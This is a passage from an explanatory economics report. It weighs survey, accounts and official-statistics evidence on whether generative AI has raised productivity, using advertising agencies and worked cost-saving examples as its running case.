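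Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both equally. For example, if clients used ChatGPT to write their own copy and every agency lost work, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of this by the end of 2024. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their pay.

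Both findings may be out of date. The records end in December 2024, and AI has since become able to finish long tasks that the chatbots of that time could only help with. People who had already adopted ChatGPT by the 2023 survey had no detectable gain in pay by the end of 2024, which suggests that an extra year of practice was not enough to raise pay. This is only weak evidence about the effect of much better tools.

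Unchanged pay and hours also do not prove that productivity stayed the same. The study has no measure of output, because its financial data on firms end in 2022. Suppose a marketing team of 20 saves 6.1% of its hours, or about 1.2 people's work. It could make 6.5% more campaigns in the same time (1 ÷ 0.939), put more work into the existing ones, spend the time checking AI output or work at an easier pace. The payroll would show the same 20 salaries and hours in every case. If the team made more campaigns, its employer might sell them or give them to clients at no extra charge, as Becky Dainter suspects happens at WAA Chosen.

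## What executives report about their whole firms

The Danish study had data on pay and hours, but not on what firms produced. Executives know their firms' sales and staff numbers, so economists have begun to ask them what AI has changed. Most say nothing has changed yet, but the average gain they report depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### Nine in ten see no effect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed American firms in November 2025, Macquarie University surveyed Australian firms in December, and the Bundesbank surveyed German firms in January 2026. The Bank of England surveyed British firms throughout those three months.

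In the March 2026 revision of a paper by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text (41%), and around 30% of firms created visual content with AI. But 89% of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. An earlier abstract of the paper put the share that saw no effect at more than 80%.

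In every country except Australia, the percentages are weighted so that firms with more employees count for more. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use AI, but the weighted figure is 91%. The weighting is probably one reason the American figure of 78% is so far above the US Census Bureau's, which was 18% of businesses in December 2025.

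Yotzov and colleagues calculated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years, counting a change of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. Only 11% of executives reported any effect, so the average among them was about 2.6%.

Employees may notice effects of AI on their work that senior executives miss, since the executives used it themselves for only about an hour and a half a week and 28% did not use it at all. When Yotzov and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 American employees the same question about their employers, the average gain was still only 0.49%.

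### Gains by industry and firm size

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker in the past 12 months, which gives the perceived gain. They also asked separately how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated a second measure:

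Revenue-based gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If AI raises a firm's revenue by 2% and reduces its staff by 1%, the revenue-based gain is 3%. Executives perceived an average gain of 1.8% in 2025, but the average revenue-based gain was 0.6%. For 2026, they expected a perceived gain of 3.0% and a revenue-based gain of 1.8%. Responses varied widely, and at least half of the executives perceived no gain in 2025.

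The revenue-based gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing and construction and in low-skill services such as shops and hotels. For 2026, executives expected gains of more than 2% in finance and in high-skill services, a group that includes information, health care and professional services.

The table shows results by firm size, from a May 2026 revision in which Baslandze and colleagues used 734 of the responses.

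| | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 employees or more |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain in 2025 | 1.67% | 2.10% |
| Perceived gain expected for 2026 | 2.97% | 3.06% |
| Revenue-based gain expected for 2026 | 1.62% | 2.41% |
| Change in employment expected for 2026 | +0.08% | −0.70% |

For 2026, executives at large and small firms expected almost the same perceived productivity gain, but the expected revenue-based gain was 0.79 percentage points higher at large firms. Nearly all of that difference comes from employment, since large firms expected to cut staff and small firms expected to add a few. Most of the large firms' advantage therefore depends on their making those cuts.

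### Why perceived gains exceed revenue

The revenue-based gain comes from executives' estimates of how much of the change in revenue and employment was due to AI, not from company accounts, although Baslandze and colleagues call it "measured" in their abstract. The same executives also estimated the change in output per worker, so the gap is between two sets of estimates from the same people.

Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue takes time to catch up and does not yet reflect improvements in quality. Executives may also count smoother workflows as productivity before these lead to any sales. In support, Baslandze and colleagues point out that the perceived gain for 2025 and the revenue-based gain expected for 2026 both average 1.8%, and are about the same in all four of the broad sectors they compare.

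The 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, which weakens this match as evidence. Executives who are optimistic about what AI did last year will probably also be optimistic about next year's revenue. A later survey could test the explanation by checking whether firms earned the extra revenue.

Some of the gap may never close. An agency that does more work for the same fees, as WAA Chosen suspects it does, could truthfully report higher output per worker and no extra revenue. Its answers would be the same a year later unless it raised its prices or sold more work. Executives may also overestimate the gain in output, which is harder to check than revenue.

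### Why the two surveys give different impressions

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped to run both American surveys, at almost the same time. Yet the results differ widely.

| Question to American executives | Period | Average gain so far | Average gain expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues: sales per employee | Three years | 0.24% | 2.25% |
| Baslandze and colleagues: output per worker | One year | 1.8% | 3.0% |
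| Baslandze and colleagues: revenue minus employment | One year | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The wording of the questions explains much of this difference. The 1.8% and 0.6% gains for 2025 come from almost the same group of executives, so differences between firms cannot explain why one is three times the other. Executives asked about "output per worker" may think of faster drafts and better decisions, but sales per employee rise only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.24% over three years and 0.6% in one year, which is still a large difference.

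Baslandze and colleagues' survey methods may account for some of the rest. Before asking about effects, they asked firms that had invested in AI to rate their reasons, including higher labour productivity, which may have encouraged people to think of gains. They also left out "unsure" answers, which raises the average if those firms had gained little. About 24% of the regular panel responded, and executives interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

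Weighting the sample of firms to match the American economy made little difference to the results of Baslandze and colleagues. The perceived gain for 2025 fell from 1.8% to 1.7%, and the revenue-based gain stayed at 0.6%. Country matters more for Yotzov and colleagues' headline forecast of a 1.4% gain over three years. About 2,500 of their responses came from Germany, where executives expected a gain of only 0.87%.

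Both surveys can also record small gains as zero. Baslandze and colleagues offered "little to no change" and, as the next option up, a rise of 1% to 5%, which they counted as 3%. Yotzov and colleagues offered no impact or a rise of up to 5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent would probably have reported no change in both surveys.

If the 89% of firms that reported no effect had each really gained 1%, the average gain would be about 1.2% instead of 0.29%. The answers are therefore compatible with an average gain of around 1% over three years, but much harder to reconcile with a gain of 10%, which executives would surely have noticed.

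### Professional services and media

Neither study reports results for advertising separately. Yotzov and colleagues publish results by industry for Britain, but official statistics there group advertising and design with law, accountancy and research in the professional and scientific sector. Publishing and broadcasting belong to information and communications, along with software and telecoms.

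| British firms | Use AI | Productivity gain, past three years | Gain expected, next three years | Employment change expected, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and scientific | 87% | 0.5% | 2.5% | −1.2% |
| Information and communications | 83% | 0.8% | 2.8% | −1.3% |
| All sectors | 71% | 0.3% | 1.9% | −1.4% |

Executives in both sectors reported gains that were above average but below 1% over three years. Agencies could have gained much more than the rest of their sector without changing its average much. For example, if agencies employed 5% of the sector's workers, a 5% gain at every agency would raise the sector's average by only a quarter of a percentage point.

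Baslandze and colleagues provide some evidence about agencies' clients. Finance chiefs rated marketing and product development as the task AI helped with most. Among firms that invested in AI, those that considered reaching or serving customers a very important reason to invest had revenue-based gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025. This is a correlation, and it was no longer statistically significant when larger employers were given more weight. Investing to reduce labour costs had no clear link with gains that year.

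### Profit and forecasts in McKinsey's survey

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted by the consultancy McKinsey from 4 May to 8 June 2026. While 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit.

McKinsey describes the 37% as essentially unchanged from the 39% in the previous year's report (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had begun to scale AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Wider use had therefore not yet led more people to report an effect on profit.

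The 37% is still much higher than the 11% of executives who reported an effect on productivity to Yotzov and colleagues. One reason is that a small cut in costs can have a large effect on profit. Suppose a firm has $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs. If AI cuts those costs by 0.5%, or $450,000, profit rises by 4.5%. Sales per employee do not change unless the firm also employs fewer people.

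McKinsey also counted any contribution to profit. Its respondents included middle managers and junior staff, who may not know how AI affected profit. McKinsey does not break down the 37% by industry. It advises companies on AI, so it has little reason to understate what AI can do, but it could also gain clients among companies that cannot turn individual gains into profit.

Results for single departments look better. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in marketing and sales, 37% said it had raised revenue there and 34% said it had cut costs. Most of the cuts were 10% or less. If marketing makes up a tenth of a firm's costs, cutting marketing costs by 10% reduces total costs by only 1%. Some of that saving may be money the firm no longer pays to an agency.

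McKinsey's results are also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said this had happened, yet 39% expected a reduction in the following year.

Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment predicted the outcomes reasonably well. But executives have much more practice forecasting sales than the effects of AI. Their average forecast was a 1.4% productivity gain from AI, though 60% of firms expected no effect.

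The same executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the reduction should come from hiring fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues asked only a subset of British firms that expected cuts how they would make them, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

### Evidence from company accounts

Company accounts allow researchers to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, without asking executives to guess AI's effect. Yotzov and colleagues matched their British survey to accounts showing each firm's value added per employee, which is roughly sales minus purchased goods and services, divided by the number of employees. A firm twice as productive as another was 4.4 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference fell to about 2 points and was only weakly statistically significant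 when they compared firms in the same industry and accounted for size, pay and other characteristics.

They also found that British firms whose productivity grew 10 percentage points faster in 2025 were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to use AI. They calculated this growth from the sales and staffing that firms reported, not from opinions about AI. Neither result shows that AI made the firms more productive, because productive firms may have more money and skilled staff to adopt it.

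Yotzov and colleagues cite Babina and colleagues, who linked AI investment to more product innovation and higher firm value. They also cite Eisfeldt and colleagues, who found that firms with workforces highly exposed to generative AI gained 5% in relative value in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Two weeks was too short for firms to reorganise around ChatGPT, so the gain reflects the profits investors expected.

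According to a headline listed on the news aggregator Feedbagel's page *Firm Data on AI*, AI adoption raised productivity at European firms by 4% without short-term job losses. This is more than ten times the average gain that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. Both figures could be right if executives fail to notice AI's effect or credit it to something else, but the headline is weak evidence for the 4% figure because it doesn't include a method.

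The method matters because firms that adopt AI may already have been improving faster than others, just as Danish chatbot users' pay was already rising faster. Suppose sales per employee rise by 10% at firms that adopt AI and by 6% at those that do not. If the adopters would have grown 3 points faster anyway, AI accounts for only 1 point of the 4-point difference.

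## How workplace savings add up to industry and national figures

A designer may make pictures in half the time while an executive at the same firm sees a gain of less than 1%, because pictures take up only part of a job and many jobs need no new pictures. An invented example shows how much of a saving on one task can remain in a firm's accounts, its industry's statistics and GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year.

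### From one task to a whole agency

At the invented agency, making images takes 20% of the hours on a typical job. AI halves that time, so the job needs 10% fewer hours. Only 40% of the agency's jobs suit AI, so the agency saves 4% of its total hours. Checking the output and training staff use up one percentage point of that saving, which leaves 3%. Labour makes up 60% of the agency's costs, so its total cost falls by 1.8%.

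The same calculation works for any task:

Cost saving = L × (h × r × j − c)

Here h is the task's share of a job's hours, r is the proportional cut in those hours, and j is the share of jobs that suit AI. c is the share of all the agency's hours spent on checking and training, and L is labour's share of total costs. For the agency, the formula gives 0.6 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.01) = 0.018. If the suitable jobs are smaller than average, j should be their share of hours, not of the number of jobs.

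The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Cost saving if halved | Cost saving if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images' share of a job's hours | 20% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Cut in image hours | 50% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Share of jobs that suit AI | 40% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Checking and training | 1% of hours | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of costs | 60% | 0.9% | Impossible (3.0% if labour were the only cost) |

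The first three assumptions matter most, and matter equally, because the formula multiplies them together. Halving any one of them removes two-thirds of the saving, because checking and training still take the same time. In practice, checking may grow with the number of jobs. If twice as many jobs suited AI but checking and training time also doubled, the saving would be 3.6% instead of 4.2%.

Case studies usually report the cut in hours on the task, but increasing that cut would add the least to the agency's total saving. If AI made pictures instantly, the agency would save only 4.2%. If it kept the 50% cut but used AI on every job, it would save 5.4%. If it halved all the work on the suitable jobs, not only the image work, it would save 11.4%. An agency that already makes pictures in half the time may therefore gain more from finding other uses for AI than from buying a faster image generator.

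The formula leaves out the price of the tools. If they cost 0.5% of the agency's budget, the saving falls to 1.3%. The formula also leaves out cuts in spending on photographers and other suppliers, though the agency's gain from these may be a loss for the suppliers. The agency saves the wages only if it stops paying for the freed hours.

If the agency makes the same advertisements in 3% fewer hours, its labour productivity rises by 3.1% (1 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.031). Its total factor productivity rises by only about 1.8%, because it still needs the same offices, equipment and purchased services.

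### Hulten's theorem

To work out what such a gain is worth to the whole country, economists often use a result that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. To a first approximation:

National gain = industry's gain × (industry's sales ÷ GDP)

Both gains are in total factor productivity. Suppose agencies in a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion sell $5 billion of services a year, so the ratio of sales to GDP is 0.5%. If every agency cuts its costs by 1.8%, together they free labour and other inputs worth $90 million. If other firms use these to make something worth $90 million, the country produces 0.009% more. The formula uses sales rather than just agencies' wages and profits because the 1.8% applies to everything agencies spend, including what they buy from other firms.

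The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs, that freed staff and equipment are put to equally valuable use, and that the change is small. A large change also alters the industry's weight. If clients spend more in total on advertisements because they are cheaper, agencies' share of the economy rises and any later saving counts for more. The reverse happens if clients spend less.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

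In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of the theorem to estimate what AI could add to the whole economy. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 4.7% of the economy, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7%.

Acemoglu's first draft, from 2024, estimated a gain of almost exactly this size, 0.71% over ten years. It then lowered the estimate to less than 0.55%, because many of the tasks that AI will take on later are harder to learn. The right decision in these tasks depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Much of advertising is like this, including the copywriter's work of trying to guess what a grocery chain's lawyers would allow.

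MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the published estimate that GDP will rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years and productivity by about 0.05% a year. GDP can rise more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in more equipment.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), found it plausible that the gain would be much larger, at 0.71 percentage points every year, or more than 7% over a decade. For Acemoglu's method to give that figure, AI would have to cut costs by 30% on tasks that make up about a quarter of the economy.

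Another reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, examines why Acemoglu's figure is so much lower than those of other economists, and begins with the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. It could automate more tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. Acemoglu's calculation covers the first two. He told MIT about the new tasks, "I don't think we know those yet".

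Calculations of this kind understate the gain because they leave out new work, such as Google's 300 short films about phones. Hulten's theorem weights each industry by its current sales, so a product that nobody sells yet has a weight of zero.

A second objection is that AI affects many industries at once. According to Bennett School's *Understanding growth in the creative industries* (2026), the creative industries made up about 5.2% of the British economy in 2023. If savings across these industries equalled 1.8% of that contribution, national productivity would rise by about 0.09%, ten times the increase in the example with agencies alone.

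The national gain is larger still if every industry becomes more productive, because firms sell to one another. An advertising agency's fee counts in its own sales and again in the sales of the cereal maker that hired it, since the price of the cereal covers the fee. The sales of all industries therefore add up to more than GDP. If they total 1.8 times GDP and every industry becomes 1.8% more productive, the national gain is 3.2%.

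This is a good reason not to judge AI by its effect on advertising, but a weaker objection to Acemoglu, who already counts tasks throughout the economy. A stronger objection is that AI is improving quickly, while his estimates of task savings come from tools that existed by 2024. If better tools double both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each, the gain is four times as large.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI seems to have the features of a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Such technologies add to productivity for many years, which is another reason to expect larger gains. But Carollo and colleagues find only a small effect so far, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

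### Approvals that hold up faster work

Some of the saving may never reach the firm's output, because another stage of the work can't keep up. At one agency, designers can finish eight advertisements a week, and the client's lawyer can check ten. AI allows the designers to finish 16. The client gets ten a week, an increase of 25% instead of 100%, and the other six join a queue. If the lawyer could check only eight, output would not rise.

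AI can also add work to the slower stages. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, describe a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that summarises client meetings and drafts follow-up emails in seconds, work that used to take an adviser 30 minutes. The tool depends on specialists elsewhere in the bank to manage data, assess risks and oversee it. Hasan and colleagues argue that simple tools move complexity from the user to other people in the organisation, including compliance staff, rather than removing it.

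They offer this as a framework and do not measure the hours the specialists spend. Their other main example is Klarna, which cut its agency costs by 25%, not the 37% they report. The 37% was AI's share of Klarna's marketing savings.

An agency could look for a bottleneck by recording when each job enters and leaves each stage. If AI shortens design but jobs then wait longer for approval, approval is probably the bottleneck. Adding a second approver to some randomly chosen teams would be a firmer test. If those teams deliver more work and the others do not, a shortage of approvers was limiting the gain from AI.

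### Returns that take years to arrive

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a new technology can make a firm look less productive before it looks more productive. They call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises. Firms first have to spend hours training people, reorganising work and developing new methods, but statisticians do not count most of the results as output. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, illustrates the curve with a stylised graph that is not based on measurements of AI.

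An agency that makes 1,000 advertisements in 20,000 hours a year can illustrate the dip. In the first year with AI, staff spend 1,000 of those hours building templates and make only 950 advertisements, so measured output per hour falls by 5%. But the agency now owns the templates, which are an asset just as a new camera would be. In the second year, the templates cut the time each advertisement takes by 10%, and the agency makes 1,111. Measured output per hour is then 11% above its original level but 17% above the year before, so comparing only the two years with AI overstates the gain.

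American agencies may have been through something similar. Their output per hour fell by 21% between 1992 and 1998 and did not pass its 1992 level until 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2004 it was 49% above its low point. Agencies were moving design work onto computers and starting to advertise on the web during the 1990s, which fits the theory. But these figures are not enough to establish the cause, and faulty price data could produce the same pattern.

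Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks some firms are now in the dip. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*), he divided firms into three groups. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have not yet produced more. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and become much more productive.

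Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a Stanford expert's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering a "harvest phase". In the August 2026 figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*, output per hour grew by 2.9% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so growth did not double from one year to the next. It may still have been high in 2025 compared with an earlier average.

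Researchers could test the theory by grouping agencies by the year they adopted AI and recording the hours each spent on training and templates. If the theory is right, productivity should dip and recover first at the early adopters, and agencies that spent more hours should later gain more. Researchers would also need to state in advance how long the dip should last. Otherwise they could explain away any disappointing result by saying the gains are still to come.

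### Prices that miss cheaper or better work

Statisticians estimate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index (a price deflator), so the result depends on which prices they collect. In a letter inviting agencies to join its price survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2023) wrote that the prices it follows typically include average billing rates for creating advertisements and fees and commissions for placing them.

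A billing rate is the price of an hour's work, not of an advertisement. The next table applies this distinction to the earlier job, which took 100 hours at $150 an hour before AI cut it to 70 hours. It assumes that the index follows the hourly rate under a time-based fee and the price of the whole job under a fixed fee. The client gets the same advertisement in every case.

| | Before AI | Time-based fee with AI | Fixed price with AI |
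|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Client pays | $15,000 | $10,500 | $15,000 |
| Price in the index | $150 an hour or $15,000 a job | $150 an hour | $15,000 a job |
| Measured output | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Measured output per hour | 100 | 100 | 143 |

Under both fees, the true gain in output per hour is 43%. Under the time-based fee, official figures show no gain, because the client's saving appears as a fall in output. If the agency raises its hourly rate to $180, its revenue rises to $12,600, but the increase counts as 20% inflation in the index, so measured output per hour still does not change. Measured productivity could therefore rise as agencies switch from time-based fees to fixed prices, even if nobody works any faster than before the switch.

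Management consulting has the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually selects a real project and multiplies the hours consultants work on it by their billing rates. If it later updates the rates but keeps the original hours, it will miss any time saved, whereas updating the hours as well lets it record the lower price.

Official price data show no sign that AI has lowered advertising agencies' prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* for American advertising agencies was almost exactly the same in May 2026 as in January. The bureau's narrower index for agency services was 11% higher in May 2026 than in September 2021. Either agencies have not cut their prices, or they charge less per job and the indexes do not record it.

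Improvements in creative quality are even harder to detect. If an agency uses AI to test 50 ideas instead of five and charges its usual fee for a much better advertisement, its revenue and price stay the same, so its measured output does not change.

Statisticians or the holding companies could collect prices and hours for a few standard jobs each year to find out how much the present index misses. If prices per job fall while billing rates hold steady, the index is missing a gain. To detect better quality, statisticians could show viewers old and new advertisements that cost the same, without saying which is which, and test how well each one works.

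### Advertisements that cancel one another

AI may help a client win sales without adding anything to the economy. For example, if two cereal makers each sell $100 million of cereal a year, one might use AI to make better advertisements and take $5 million of sales from the other. It can report a 5% rise in revenue, but people buy no more cereal than before. If its rival then uses AI to win those sales back, both companies return to $100 million.

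If the two companies spend an extra $1 million on advertising to compete with each other, their agencies' revenue rises by $1 million, but GDP does not. Statisticians treat advertising as a cost of selling cereal and subtract it when they calculate what the cereal makers add to the economy. If the agencies hire more staff for the work, other firms lose people who could have made something else.

Advertising does not always cancel out in this way. It can help people find a product they would otherwise have missed, or help a small firm compete with a large one and so bring down prices. Ju and Aral's test on X measured clicks and viewing time for one think tank's report, not sales across a market, so it cannot show how often this happens.

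In a better experiment, a brand would advertise more in some randomly chosen towns, and researchers would record the sales there of all competing brands and of close substitutes such as porridge. If the brand gains what its competitors lose, the advertising has only moved sales from them. This would show the effect of one company's extra advertising, but to learn what happens when AI makes advertising cheaper for everyone, researchers would have to persuade the competitors to advertise more in the same towns.

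### Official figures in the United States and Britain

American figures on agency output end in 2022. The table takes output from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* and prices from its *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. Hours and output per hour come from separate series by the bureau. All figures except price changes are index numbers, with 2017 as 100.

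| US advertising agencies | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour | Change in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 109.3 | 105.8 | 103.3 | +0.8% |
| 2020 | 110.1 | 97.5 | 113.0 | −1.8% |
| 2021 | 121.5 | 98.2 | 123.7 | +0.2% |
| 2022 | 129.7 | 112.6 | 115.1 | +7.2% |
| 2023 | Not available | 109.6 | Not available | +1.0% |
| 2024 | Not available | 109.7 | Not available | Not available |

The 2022 figures show how much measured productivity depends on the price index. Agencies' output rose by 6.7% and their prices by 7.2%, so their revenue rose by about 14%, almost exactly as fast as hours worked. The 7% fall in output per hour therefore came almost entirely from the price adjustment. If prices had risen by only 0.2%, as in 2021, the same revenue and hours would have given a fall of about 0.5%.

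Some of the prices used in that adjustment were probably billing rates. If agencies raised their rates in 2022 because wages were rising and also finished each job in fewer hours, the index would have recorded only the higher rates.

For 2025, the only data are the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on hours worked in the wider group of advertising and related services. Hours fell 7.4% that year, about as steeply as in 2009, during a deep recession. The American economy was growing in 2025, so a recession cannot explain the fall. AI could be part of the reason, but so could the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic and clients' decisions to do more work themselves. In its August 2026 release, the Bureau reported 2025 productivity for 30 selected service industries, which did not include advertising or design.

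British advertising and marketing had an output per hour of £53 in 2023, the latest year published, compared with £36 for the creative industries and £43 for the whole economy, according to the government's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS, 2025). Output is measured as value added, so a high figure may come from high prices or profits and does not show that staff work quickly.

Inflation-adjusted output per hour in the creative industries fell by about 5% between 2022 and 2023. AI may have had little to do with this, and the figures on hours are unreliable. They come partly from household surveys by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that fewer and fewer people answer, and statistics based on one of these surveys temporarily lost their official accreditation in October 2024.

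DCMS (2026) estimates that the output of the creative industries grew by 4.6% in 2024, while the whole economy grew by 1.0%. Most of the creative industries' growth came from software and computer services, which grew by 8.7%, while advertising and marketing grew by only 2.1%, according to The Creative Industries, a website for the sector. There are no matching figures for hours worked, so we can't tell whether agencies became more productive. If their hours also rose by 2.1%, output per hour did not change, but if their hours fell by 3%, it rose by more than 5%.

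A more recent release from DCMS (2026) has monthly estimates up to June 2026, but they cover the creative industries as one group. Software makes up enough of that group to hide a change in advertising.

Design is even harder to track because many designers work outside the design industry, for banks, hospitals, energy companies and other firms (Design Council, *Design Economy 2026 FAQs*, 2026). If a bank's designers use AI to work twice as fast, any gain appears in the figures for banking. The official list of industries dates from 2007, and DCMS describes the list's codes for the creative sectors as only a "best fit". According to the Bennett School, standard measures also do not always capture the sector's project work, complex supply chains and intangible assets, such as brands and designs.

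### A weak national signal

National figures avoid some of these problems because they include the agency, its suppliers and its clients, so work that moves between them doesn't count as a gain. But they also combine the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that influences productivity. Furman calculates that American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

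In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman describes the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large", but finds a clearer effect on demand. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. Building data centres can raise GDP for a while even if nobody uses them well, and the simulation leaves out any benefit from using AI at work, so these figures are not evidence that AI saves time in agencies or anywhere else.

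The first figure is small compared with the spending because most of the equipment comes from abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that.

Economists also disagree about what the productivity figures show. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that total factor productivity did not drive the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025, and that it was falling in 2026. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) recorded a 0.8% rise in total factor productivity in American private business in 2025, although growth had slowed for two years in a row. In Britain, the ONS estimates that it fell by 0.6% in 2024, to 0.7% below its 2019 level. Any of these figures could include a gain from AI, if productivity would otherwise have grown more slowly or fallen further.

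Furman is more optimistic than his description of the evidence might suggest. He told Yicai in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to American labour productivity in total since 2019, and that annual growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. That total is close to the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade, though Acemoglu was estimating total factor productivity, which usually grows more slowly. Even if every advertising agency had achieved the 1.8% saving in the invented example, that would account for less than a fiftieth of the half point.
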